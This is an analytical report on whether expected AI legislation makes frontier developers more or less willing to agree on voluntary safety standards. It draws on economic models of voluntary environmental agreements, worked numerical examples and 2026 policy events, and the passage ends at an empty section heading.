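# Does the prospect of AI regulation make developers less willing to agree on safety standards?

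## What does the question mean, and what would count as an answer?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies, most of them rivals in building advanced AI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. It commits each company to internal safety controls, outside auditors and oversight by its board. No law required them to sign, but the accord states that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

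A *voluntary agreement* is a set of commitments that several firms make together without being legally required to, whether or not a government is involved. Much of the world's AI safety policy has so far relied on such agreements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists, among others, the commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023, a code of conduct from the G7 countries, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. The question mainly concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies can sign an agreement knowing that a law may follow. When eight of the 15 companies joined in September 2023, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)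 that it would also "continue to pursue bipartisan legislation".

The question is whether expecting a law makes developers more or less willing to agree with one another on safety standards. Comparing when laws looked likely with when firms signed agreements would not settle it, because "expecting a law" and "agreeing" each cover several things that do not always change together.

### What a firm expects when it expects a law

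The *regulatory threat* is what firms believe about how likely, how strict and how near a future law is. A developer deciding whether to join its rivals in a shared programme of outside audits will want to know how likely a law is to pass and how strict it would be, since publishing a safety plan costs much less than passing an audit before every release. The date matters because a duty that starts in six months would need the same engineers as the voluntary programme, while one five years away may be too far off for anyone to plan for. The developer will also ask whether firms can still avert the law by behaving well.

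One of these beliefs can change without the others. In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of the US Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expected the new majorities to press for legislation on the safety of frontier models, but thought the scope and timing of any law uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House. The election therefore made a law more likely without settling how strict it would be or when it would come.

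Developers also face more than one possible law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state laws, with safety audits in Illinois and a new scheme for validating AI auditors in California, as well as a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many of the accord's principles. Congress could also override state laws with federal law, which is called *federal preemption*. A developer might then be nearly certain that a federal law is coming and still expect it to be milder than what some states already require. The contents of the law also affect *carry-over*, the share of a firm's voluntary effort that later counts towards complying with the law. For example, a firm that pays for outside auditors wastes part of that money if the law requires something else.

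The answer also depends on whether firms believe they can still avert the law, which is easy to overlook. A *conditional threat* is a prospect of law that becomes less likely if firms act well enough by themselves. An *unconditional expectation* is a belief that the law will come whatever they do. In an invented example, a law would cost the industry 100 and has a 70% chance of passing. A voluntary agreement would cost 30, and that spending would not reduce the cost of complying with the law. If the agreement would cut the chance of the law to 20%, the industry can expect to pay 50 with the agreement (30, plus a fifth of 100) and 70 without it, so firms have a financial reason to agree. If the chance stays at 70% either way, the industry can expect to pay 100 with the agreement and 70 without it, so they have a financial reason not to. Asking firms only how likely the law is would miss this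 difference, because they would answer 70% in both cases.

*Forestalling* means acting voluntarily so that a law does not pass. Many economists call it preemption, which can be confused with federal preemption of state law. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who must work to get a law through the legislature. The regulator puts in less effort when the firm has already cleaned up part of its pollution, because there is less left to gain. The law therefore becomes less likely to pass as the firm cleans up more on its own.

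### What counts as agreement

Agreement also has four parts: how many firms join, how demanding the terms are, whether anyone enforces them, and whether the firms comply. Participation is the easiest to observe, so people tend to use it as a proxy for the other three. But even participation can be misjudged. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign.

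Standards can be enforced without courts. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes industry self-regulation in AI as an arrangement in which the participants set the standards themselves, and reputation, contracts and pressure between firms hold them to those standards. Such arrangements vary a great deal in force. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds good results from voluntary pledges in a model of an AI race, but in that model peers or an institution punish those who break their pledges. The finding does not extend to pledges that a firm can drop without penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* warns that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

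The American chemical industry shows that participation in a voluntary programme can be a poor measure of its effect. The industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, partly to improve a bad public image and partly to avoid costly government regulation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) draws on several studies of the programme by Lenox and colleagues. More polluting companies were generally more likely to join, but members then cut their toxic emissions no faster than comparable companies outside the programme, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. For its first decade, the programme let members monitor themselves and had no record of expelling anyone.

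An expected law could produce that pattern. If an industry hopes to persuade legislators that it can police itself, a long list of members is useful evidence, and soft terms are the easiest way to lengthen the list. The threat of a law then raises participation and lowers the demands on members. Lenox's comparison of members with non-members cannot prove that this happened in the chemical industry, since both groups faced the same threat. *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a broader evidence review by the UK government, has broadly similar findings. It concludes that the threat of state regulation can motivate firms to set up self-regulation and to improve it, but that monitoring without an explicit threat may do more to improve results.

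Lenox also sorts companies by whether they join the programme and whether they do the work. Leaders do both, laggards only join, loners only do the work, and free riders do neither. A count of signatories therefore lumps leaders together with laggards and misses the loners.

### Who agrees with whom

A loner in Lenox's sense practises *unilateral self-regulation*, restraint that one firm adopts alone. AI developers usually do this through a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. A firm that writes one has not agreed to anything with its rivals, but its reasons for restraint may depend on what they do. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* quotes the developer Anthropic explaining that it dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are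 blazing ahead". If we take that explanation at face value, a company in that position could weaken its own framework and still be quite willing to sign a joint one. It would then be wrong to count the weakened framework as a fall in the company's willingness to agree.

Responsible Care was an agreement among chemical companies, with no government involved. When firms negotiate an agreement with a government, the government can offer something in return. Fleckinger and Glachant give the example of European, Japanese and Korean carmakers, who agreed with the European Commission to reduce the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. They write that in agreements of this type the regulator undertakes to refrain from further measures, whereas a firm that restrains itself alone receives no such promise. In the usual American form, which is looser, an agency sets goals in advance and invites companies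 to meet them. The US Environmental Protection Agency listed 62 such programmes in June 2008. The White House accord also involves a government, but its text keeps the option of legislation open, so it offers signatories little of the security that an agreement of the European type would.

Writers on AI often call all of these self-regulation. *Beyond Training* applies the term to an industry body, individual companies' frameworks and the 2023 White House commitments, which is reasonable for its purposes, since none of them has an independent certifier. But the differences matter when studying the effect of expected law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm restrains itself first to weaken the threat of regulation, which would otherwise give the regulator a strong position in negotiating an agreement. More restraint by the firm on its own therefore leads to a worse negotiated agreement.

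Some voluntary arrangements fall outside the question. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government early access to a model so that officials can examine its security risks. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) distinguishes this kind of review from industry self-regulation. BBB National Programs is close to self-regulation programmes and may have an interest in the distinction, but the distinction is sound because a company can show its model to officials without agreeing on any standard with its rivals.

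### Free-riding and crowding out

*Free-riding* means benefiting from other firms' restraint without exercising restraint oneself. It is a risk in AI safety because the damage from an accident spreads beyond the developer that caused it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet competition gives every developer a strong incentive to cut corners. Wildeford makes the same point about pledges in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, arguing that everyone gains if all the companies keep them, but a company that breaks its pledge moves faster and spends less.

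Suppose safety testing costs each of five developers 3 units of money, and each developer that tests saves every developer, itself included, 1 unit by preventing accidents and scandals. A developer that tests alone loses 2. If all five test, each gains 2, but a developer that skips testing while the other four test gains 4. All five would therefore prefer an agreement to test over no agreement, but each would most prefer to stay out of it while the others test.

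The prospect of a law does not by itself solve this free-rider problem. If an agreement prevents a law, the companies that didn't sign avoid the law too, so they get another benefit from the agreement without joining it.

*Crowding out* means that one form of control reduces the use of another. A developer may abandon plans for joint testing because a statute will soon prescribe its own tests. The reverse can also happen, when a legislator drops a bill because developers have already signed an agreement. This report's question is about the first effect, but the evidence also reflects the second.

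### Three candidate answers

One possible answer is that the prospect of regulation makes firms more willing to agree on standards, because they hope to avert a law or influence what goes into it. If so, more firms should join agreements, and on tougher terms, as a law becomes more likely, and agreements should weaken when a bill fails. Lenox leans toward this view, at least about firms' motives, and regards the threat of future regulation as the most obvious pressure on companies to regulate themselves.

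The opposite answer is that expected law discourages agreement. Developers have less reason to adopt a private standard that a public one will soon replace. Adopting one could also show legislators what the industry is able to meet, and they may take the voluntary terms as a starting point and ask for more. If this is right, talks between firms should stall as a bill advances, and agreements should be most likely to succeed when no law is expected.

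Another view is that expected law encourages agreement only up to a point. Firms have no reason to agree if a law is too remote to need averting or so certain that they can't avert it, so agreement should peak somewhere in between. This fits Fleckinger and Glachant's argument that a firm would have no incentive to enter an agreement if the regulator legislated first and negotiated afterwards. The turning point could be the day the law passes, or an earlier moment when firms conclude that nothing they do will make a difference, rather than a particular probability.

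In February 2025, Wildeford described voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law, which is hard to reconcile with this last view. In his account, companies try out a practice, it spreads through the industry, and if too few follow it, the government makes it binding, much as early airlines' voluntary standards later contributed to federal aviation rules. Under this process, firms could keep agreeing to standards after giving up hope of averting a law, because those standards would supply the law's contents. The aviation case shows that private standards can come before law, but not whether the airlines adopted them because they expected regulation.

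The answer may also depend on which outcome is measured. The prospect of a law might lead more firms to join negotiations over standards, but make each firm less willing to accept demanding terms.

### Why comparing dates misleads

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox reports that investors also marked down the shares of chemical companies that had no part in it. A disaster of that size gives legislators a reason to act, but it also gives companies a reason to repair their shared reputation, even if no legislature acts. So when an industry launches a safety programme a few years after a disaster, while new laws are under discussion, we can't tell from the timing alone whether the companies were responding to the laws or to the disaster.

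The same difficulty arises with AI in 2026. Crowell & Moring connect a series of security breaches by AI agents with the wave of state lawmaking, and the Hindustan Times presents reports of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems as background to the accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Suppose a breach alarms customers so much that three more developers become willing to sign a joint standard. The breach also makes a law more likely, and that prospect makes one developer unwilling to sign. The number of willing signatories rises by two just as the law becomes more likely. Anyone comparing the dates would conclude that the prospect of a law encourages agreement, although in this example it discourages it.

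The opposite error is also possible. If the prospect of regulation encourages developers to agree on standards, and their agreements then make laws less likely, strong agreements will tend to coincide with a low prospect of regulation. This would make the encouraging effect hard to detect.

The reasons firms give for agreeing to standards are weak evidence on their own. The chemical industry's association openly said that avoiding government intervention was one of its motives. The signatories of the 2026 accord committed themselves to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But trade associations exist in large part to keep the cost of regulation down, so they have an incentive to claim they succeeded, and executives signing a pledge in front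 of cameras will naturally present it as a matter of conviction.

Better evidence would come from cases in which the prospect of law changed for reasons unrelated to accidents or alarm, such as a court ruling or an election fought over other issues. Comparing companies that faced a coming law with similar companies that did not would also help. The American election of November 2026 is weaker evidence, because public alarm about AI helped to decide it. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The election changed the outlook for legislation overnight, and a month later the accord's signatories accepted target dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But public alarm may well have made the companies act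 sooner too.

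## Why would the prospect of a law bring firms to act or agree?

Economists have studied this question mostly in the case of pollution. Their models leave out accidents and public alarm, so they isolate the effect of a prospective law. In these models, restraint is costly, and a firm accepts it only to avoid a larger cost.

### What a firm will accept to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a negotiation between a regulator and a polluting firm. If the two agree, the firm cuts its pollution by an amount q and the regulator gives up on a law. If they don't, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and the law requires a cut of R. Writing C(q) for the cost of cutting q units, the firm accepts the agreement if

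C(q) ≤ p × C(R).

A firm will agree only if the agreement costs it no more than the law would on average. The same condition applies to an industry if its members act as one, which is a common assumption in this literature.

Suppose that cutting q units costs a firm q squared, so that each further unit costs more than the last, and that a law would require a cut of 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 25 without an agreement, so it will agree to cut up to 5 units. That is twice the 2.5 units the law would achieve on average, and the firm will accept it because, in this example, half the cut costs only a quarter as much. If the law has a 64% chance of passing, the firm will agree to cut up to 8 units, and if the law is certain, it will agree to the full 10.

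This is the most the firm will accept, which may be more than it ends up doing. The regulator also has a minimum. Suppose each unit is worth 20 to the public. The best requirement is then 10 units, which brings benefits of 200 and costs of 100, for a net benefit of 100. At a 64% chance of passing, the law is worth 64 on average. An agreement on 4 units is also worth 64 (80 minus 16), so the regulator will accept 4 units or more, and the two sides can settle anywhere between 4 and 8. At a 25% chance, the range runs from about 1.3 to 5. Both ends of the range rise when the law is more likely to pass, but the outcome within it depends on who bargains better. In their 1997 working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli concluded that the agreed level generally rises with the law's chance of passing, and that a high enough chance makes the best level for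 society possible but doesn't guarantee it.

With a single firm, they found that some agreement always benefits both sides. Fleckinger and Glachant get the same result in their related model, because both sides prefer a certain, moderate cut to a gamble between a large cut and none, and because the regulator avoids the effort of getting a law through the legislature. A voluntary cut may also cost less than the same cut under a law because the firm can choose its own method, according to *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*. If the voluntary cut cost half as much in the illustration, a 50% chance of the law would be enough to make the firm accept all 10 units.

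The condition also shows that a law's probability is a poor measure of its threat. In the illustration, a law that is certain to pass but requires only 5 units costs the firm 25, the same as the expected cost of a 25% chance of a law requiring 10. A stricter bill may not be a greater threat, because firms have more reason to lobby against it. Doubling the requirement from 10 units to 20 raises the cost from 100 to 400, so the threat grows unless the bill's chance of passing falls to a quarter of what it was or less.

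### What the firm gets in return

Often an agreement only makes the law less likely, rather than ruling it out as assumed so far. Suppose that signing would cut the chance of the law from 64% to 52%, and that work under the agreement would count in full towards complying with the law. The most the firm would accept then falls from 8 units to 5. A government that wants a demanding agreement therefore needs both a believable threat to pass the law and a believable promise not to pass it if firms sign. The White House accord of September 2026 contained no such promise.

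The policy itself can make the threat depend on the firms' behaviour. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, analysed a scheme in which farmers try to meet a pollution goal voluntarily and face a tax if they miss it. The farmers then don't have to guess how legislators will respond if the goal is met.

Segerson and Miceli take the chance of a law as given, although in practice lobbying affects it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) let a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete to influence the legislature, and found that a voluntary agreement still emerged and improved welfare. Glachant (2004) reached a less favourable result when he assumed that the agreement is not legally binding and that the polluter can lobby the legislature. The agreement never achieved the best outcome for society, though in some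 cases it did better than the law.

### Acting before anyone asks

Firms can also restrain themselves without negotiating with a regulator. In March 1995, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales and trading to try to prevent legal restrictions. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett cite this case in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) and model how such restraint can work.

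Their model has three stages. In the first, a group of identical firms choose how much pollution, if any, to cut voluntarily. They can't reverse this choice.

In the second stage, consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise politically. Organising has a fixed cost, because consumers must find out how the pollution affects them, learn which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. In the model, this cost is zero for firms, which are few and know their own business. If consumers organise, both sides lobby, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each spends. Any cut the law requires is added to the voluntary cut.

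In the third stage, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Pollution control raises their costs, which lowers profits and raises prices. Consumers pay those higher prices, so they don't want unlimited control.

The firms know all this when they make their first choice, so they can work out how a voluntary cut would affect the political fight. Once they have removed some of the pollution, consumers gain less from each further cut and have less reason to lobby for one. The firms have more reason to resist further cuts because they have already made the cheap ones. In the earlier illustration, the first unit costs a firm 1 and the ninth costs 17, so a firm that has already cut 8 units will pay much more to avoid another than one that has cut none. Maxwell and colleagues describe this as making consumers "soft" and firms "tough".

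Voluntary restraint can also prevent a campaign for a law altogether. Campaigning takes resources, and consumers get a voluntary cut without it, so the firms can offer less than a law would require and still leave consumers no worse off than if they had campaigned. To prevent the law at the lowest cost, the firms offer just enough to make consumers indifferent between campaigning and not campaigning.

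### How the cost of organising affects restraint

The paper's Proposition 1 describes how much firms restrain themselves as the cost to consumers of organising changes, assuming that the firms coordinate perfectly. If that cost is above an upper threshold, consumers would not campaign even against firms that had done nothing, so the firms do nothing. Below the threshold, the firms restrain themselves enough to forestall the law, and they do more as organising gets cheaper. This may hold all the way down to zero cost, or there may be a lower threshold below which forestalling the law costs firms more than it saves them, and voluntary restraint drops sharply to nothing. Firms that act separately can forestall the law only over a narrower range of costs.

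*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), by two of the same economists, uses a simpler model with one industry and one green group, which must pay a fixed cost to campaign for a bill. With the numbers used above, the bill has a 64% chance of passing if there is a campaign, and it would raise the industry's total cut to 10 units. Each unit is worth 20 to the group. If the firms have done nothing, a campaign is worth 128 to the group on average (64% of 200). If they have already cut 5 units, it is worth only 64 (64% of 100). The firms expect to pay 64 if they do nothing and the campaign goes ahead, so they won't spend more than that to prevent it.

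| Cost of a campaign | Voluntary cut needed to prevent it | Cost of that cut to the firms | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, as no one would campaign anyway |
| 100 | 2.2 | 5 | Cut 2.2 units |
| 64 | 5 | 25 | Cut 5 units |
| 25.6 | 8 | 64 | Cut 8 units, the most they will accept |
| 12.8 | 9 | 81 | Nothing, and the campaign goes ahead |

Between the last two rows, the firms go from cutting 8 units to cutting none because a cut that fails to prevent the campaign only adds to their costs. If they cut 5 units when a campaign costs 12.8, the campaign still goes ahead. They then pay 25 if the bill fails and 100 if it passes, or 73 on average, compared with 64 if they had done nothing.

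The drop does not have to happen. In the full model, consumers who organise must also spend money on lobbying. Suppose organising is free but an effective campaign still takes 30 in lobbying. The firms can then prevent the campaign by cutting about 7.7 units at a cost of 59, which is less than the 64 they expect to lose if it goes ahead. The firms' own lobbying costs have a similar effect. If fighting the bill would cost them 20, their expected loss rises to 84, and even the 9-unit cut in the last row becomes worthwhile.

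The drop is therefore most likely where consumers can organise and lobby cheaply. According to Maxwell and colleagues, consumers tend to spend heavily on lobbying when further cuts remain valuable to them, or when cuts quickly become so expensive that firms strongly resist them. They report that numerical examples easily produce patterns both with and without the drop.

The drop is so abrupt in this model also because the group either campaigns or does not, and because the firms know exactly what a campaign would cost. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, by contrast, every voluntary cut makes a law a little less likely. Even a partial cut therefore benefits a firm, and a firm that faces only the threat of legislation always makes at least a small cut.

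Lyon and Maxwell also considered firms that are unsure what a campaign would cost. In one simulation, where the law would require a cut of 0.5, greater uncertainty raised the firms' best voluntary cut from 0.32 to 0.37, because they wanted to guard against a group that could campaign cheaply. When campaigns were much cheaper on average, greater uncertainty lowered the best cut from 0.45 to 0.39, as the firms then tried to prevent only the most expensive campaigns.

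### When a likelier law brings less restraint

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat of regulation. Her 1998 model with Miceli supports this, since the firm agrees to more as the law becomes more likely. Lyon and Maxwell found a less regular pattern.

Take the same illustration, but fix the cost of a campaign at 20 and vary the bill's chance of passing:

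- Below 10%, a campaign is not worth its cost, so the firms do nothing.
- Between 10% and about 17%, they forestall the bill, and the cut they need to make rises from nothing to about 4 units.
- Between about 17% and 75%, they do nothing and take their chances with the bill. At 50%, for example, preventing the campaign would take a cut of 8 units at a cost of 64, while doing nothing costs 50 on average.
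- Above about 75%, they forestall the bill again, with cuts of about 9 units.

In this example, firms show some voluntary restraint when a bill has a 15% chance of passing, but none when it has a 50% chance. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue slowly gains political support, there might therefore be some early voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst. The quiet period shrinks as campaigns become more expensive, and with these numbers it disappears once a campaign costs more than about 30.

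The two models differ because Segerson and Miceli's regulator can promise to drop the law, while Lyon and Maxwell's campaigners cannot promise not to campaign. If a campaign had a 50% chance of producing a law, both sides would prefer a deal to cut 5 units. The campaigners would gain 100 instead of an expected 80, and the firms would pay 25 instead of an expected 50. But once the firms had made those cuts, a campaign would still bring the group another 50 on average at a cost of 20. The group would therefore campaign anyway, and the firms know this in advance. So a more likely law should strengthen voluntary agreements more reliably when the regulator or campaigners can commit to not pursuing it after a deal.

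### Who gains when firms forestall a law

Maxwell and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, firms and consumers both do better when a voluntary cut prevents a law than when firms show no restraint and the government regulates them. Consumers can benefit even though the voluntary cut is usually smaller than the one the law would have required.

Firms must benefit from forestalling the law, since they wouldn't do it otherwise. The argument that consumers also benefit has two steps. First, consumers who campaign do better if firms have already restrained themselves, because they end up with more pollution control in total and spend less on lobbying. Second, if consumers then choose not to campaign, that choice must be at least as good for them as campaigning against the restrained firms, and therefore better than campaigning against firms that had done nothing.

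In the illustration with a campaign cost of 64, the firms cut 5 units voluntarily, which is worth 100 to the campaigners. If the firms had done nothing, the campaign would have brought benefits of 128 on average, or 64 after subtracting its cost. The firms pay 25 instead of the 64 they would have expected to pay.

Consumers gain because they save the cost of the campaign, even though pollution is cut by only 5 units, compared with an average of 6.4 under the bill. In the model, all consumers are identical and share the cost of organising equally, so they all benefit. Someone who suffers from the pollution but would never have helped pay for the campaign would be better off with the bill.

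The result also compares forestalling only with the law that lobbying would have produced. That law is already too weak, because consumers outnumber firms and so each consumer is more tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Forestalling can move pollution control even further from the best level for society.

The first step of the argument depends on the assumption that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. If this effect were large, voluntary restraint could weaken consumers' position in a campaign, and they might accept a poor offer just because the alternative had got worse. Maxwell and colleagues also assume that voluntary control costs the same as control under a law, which they consider cautious because self-regulation would look better if it were cheaper.

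The assumption that restraint is binding matters most for AI. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms can bind themselves by building the cut into their production technology, selling an environmental group the right to dictate how they produce, or irrevocably tying their brand to the cut through advertising. They write that non-binding restraint has no strategic effect, since consumers have no reason to give up a campaign for something firms can take back. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, and Anthropic has already dropped a guarantee from its own. Campaigners could return whenever a developer backslides, which would put some pressure on it to keep its word, but the model does not capture this because it has only one round.

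Voluntary restraint can also leave society worse off if a regulator negotiates with the firm afterwards, because the earlier restraint weakens the agreement they reach. Fleckinger and Glachant found that the firm restrains itself in this case only if the regulator is a strong enough bargainer, and that society is then worse off than if the firm had waited. Without the negotiation, voluntary restraint benefits society in their model, as it does in Maxwell and colleagues' work. Both results require that the regulator can influence whether a law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, voluntary restraint does not affect welfare.

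Some American states pay for offices that represent consumers when regulators set utility prices. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that such funding can lead firms to restrain themselves where consumers previously posed no threat, but can also make campaigning so cheap that firms stop trying to prevent it. In the illustration, if the government pays half the cost of a campaign that would otherwise cost 25.6, the firms abandon their 8-unit cut, and the campaigners' average benefit after costs falls from 160 to about 115.

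### Shaping a law that firms expect anyway

Firms may also restrain themselves to influence what a law contains. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* reports that the aluminium company Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. A plea was made for any law allocating emissions permits to take such past progress into account. If legislators agreed, Alcoa's early cuts would be worth more with the law than without it. A firm that expects credit for its earlier cuts therefore has a reason to make them even if it is sure that a law is coming.

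However, *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that firms have also entered voluntary agreements when there was no strong threat of a law. A pending bill may therefore do less to bring about an agreement than these models suggest.

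## When does an expected law make firms hold back?

In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, voluntary restraint can drop suddenly to zero when preventing a law would cost firms more than it saves them. Firms that expect a law may also refuse even a cheap agreement for other reasons. The simplest is that the agreement would not change their prospects enough to be worth the money.

### What the agreement has to change

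In an invented example, complying with a law would cost a firm 100 and a voluntary agreement would cost it 25. The agreement lowers the law's probability from p0 to p1. If none of the work done under the agreement counts towards complying with the law, the firm saves money by agreeing when

25 + 100 × p1 < 100 × p0.

If all of the work counts (full carry-over), the firm needs to spend only another 75 if the law passes, so the condition becomes

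25 + 75 × p1 < 100 × p0.

| Change in the law's probability | Expected cost without the agreement | Expected cost with it, no carry-over | Expected cost with it, full carry-over | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 0 | 10 | 25 | 25 | Refuses either way |
| 50% to 10% | 50 | 35 | 32.5 | Agrees either way |
| 95% to 90% | 95 | 115 | 92.5 | Refuses without carry-over, agrees with it |

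In the first row, the agreement removes the threat of a law completely, but the firm still refuses because it expected to lose only 10. In the last row, the agreement barely affects the law, but the firm agrees if at least about 89% of the work counts toward complying with the law, since it would probably have to do that work anyway.

If the agreement in the middle row cut the probability only to 45%, the firm would refuse with or without carry-over. The firm's decision depends on how far the agreement changes the probability and how much of the work carries over.

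Without carry-over, the agreement has to lower the probability of the law by more than 25 percentage points, however likely the law was at the start. With full carry-over, the required reduction shrinks as the law becomes more likely, from about 17 points at an initial probability of 50% to less than 2 points at 95%. A more likely law can therefore make agreement easier if the work carries over.

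If the agreement doesn't change the law's probability, firms can at best break even by signing, and only if the law is certain to pass and all the work counts toward complying with it. They then pay the same 25 earlier than they had to, so they need some other reason to sign. The example also treats the industry as a single firm, which makes agreement look easier than it is.

### Whether early work will count

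Firms usually have to decide whether to act early before they know how much of their work will carry over, because legislators settle that when they write the law. Carry-over is high if the law accepts private standards as a way of complying, but it can also be negative, meaning that early work makes complying more expensive. The polluting firm from the previous section pays q squared to cut q units. If a new law requires every firm to cut 5 units from its current level, a firm that waited pays 25. A firm that had already cut 5 units has used up its cheapest options, so the next 5 cost it 75, in addition to the 25 it already spent.

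That risk helps explain why Alcoa wanted climate legislation to count its past emissions cuts. AI developers are less exposed to it because the AI laws under discussion mostly require practices such as audits, rather than improvements on a company's own record. A developer is more likely to find that the auditor it hired or the tests it ran don't meet the legal standard.

A government can try to remove this uncertainty by promising carry-over in advance. According to the Cato Institute article that reported Alcoa's cuts, George W. Bush's administration promised firms credit for reducing their greenhouse gas emissions early if mandatory limits ever came in. The scheme would probably work poorly, according to the article, because firms could claim credit for reductions they would have made anyway or exaggerate how much they would otherwise have emitted. It would also be expensive to run, and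 that spending would bring a benefit only if a law passed.

The promise also gave some firms a reason to want the law, since their credits would be worthless without it. Meanwhile, the administration was pressing industries for voluntary pledges that would reduce the demand for a law, so its two policies worked against each other. In the three-case example, carry-over likewise makes firms more willing to sign but gives them less reason to fight the law afterwards. Once a firm has joined the agreement, the law would cost it another 100 without carry-over but only 75 with it.

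Firms may also hold back because they expect something better than an agreement if the bill fails. In early 1993, Bill Clinton's administration floated several energy taxes, but strong opposition had made it give up by June. Its climate plan later that year instead offered voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year to encourage energy-efficient technology. According to the Cato Institute article, an industry that expects such an outcome has more reason to fight the bill and less reason to regulate itself beforehand. An AI developer might similarly put off paying for safety research that it expects the government to fund.

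### Waiting for the details

A firm that is certain a law is coming may still not know what the law will require. Suppose it will demand one of two testing systems, each equally likely and each costing 25 to build. A firm that builds one now has an even chance of having to build the other later, so it expects to pay 37.5, compared with 25 if it waits. Economists call the chance to decide later a *real option*, and here it is worth 12.5. Acting early makes sense only if it brings at least that much in other benefits.

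Waiting is worth less if the firm can adapt what it has built. If half of one system could be reused in the other, waiting would save only 6.25. Most research on the subject concerns energy companies, whose investments are hard to reverse. A power company can't turn a coal plant into a wind farm, but an AI developer can move its testing team to new tests within weeks. Developers should therefore have less reason than power companies to delay work like testing, though a public promise to stop training at a certain level of capability is harder to revise quietly.

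Research is mixed on whether firms wait. Schwark (2009), in *The influence of regulatory uncertainty on investments*, notes historical cases in which firms reduced, postponed or cancelled investments because of regulatory uncertainty, but also finds valid arguments for investing early.

Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies’ investments in Germany* (2017) describes a survey by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research in which 9.1% of German companies said they had postponed investments because of energy policy and regulation. The figure was 36.2% among companies with a turnover above €50 million. These larger companies are more comparable to frontier developers, but most of them reported no delay. The answers may also overstate the effect, since companies that dislike a policy have a reason to blame it for their decisions.

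Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about regulation doesn't necessarily make companies wait. They studied companies that generated 80% of Germany's power and were unsure about the future rules of the EU's carbon trading scheme. But the scheme already applied to these companies, so their position was more like that of a firm facing a 95% chance of a law than that of a firm watching a contested bill.

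More recent German evidence suggests that doubt about whether a policy will last can hold firms back more than the policy itself. Researchers at the Frankfurt School (2026), a business school, compared corporate investment before and after a ruling that made the government's climate commitments look unreliable. The green share of companies' capital spending fell from about 16% to 10.4%. Companies could still raise money and their overall investment stayed moderate, so the researchers attribute the fall to lost confidence in the policy. They argue that firms can't finance projects that take five to ten years to pay back if the government might reverse course. Since they compared averages before and after the ruling, other changes at the time could explain part of the fall.

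Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about carbon pricing. Firms that considered climate policy credible were far more willing to invest than firms that did not, and this gap was larger than the full effect of the carbon price. But firms that trust climate policy may also differ in other ways, such as being greener to begin with.

This fits the three-case example. With full carry-over, the firm agrees when the agreement cuts the law's probability from 95% to 90%, but refuses when the cut is from 50% to 45%. The work is the same, but the firm is less likely to need it in the second case. If AI developers think this way, they would be least willing to agree while bills keep appearing and failing, and more willing once a law looks settled. The comparison with green investment is limited, though, because many green projects are profitable only if the policy survives, whereas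 safety testing can pay for itself by preventing accidents.

### Showing that compliance is cheap

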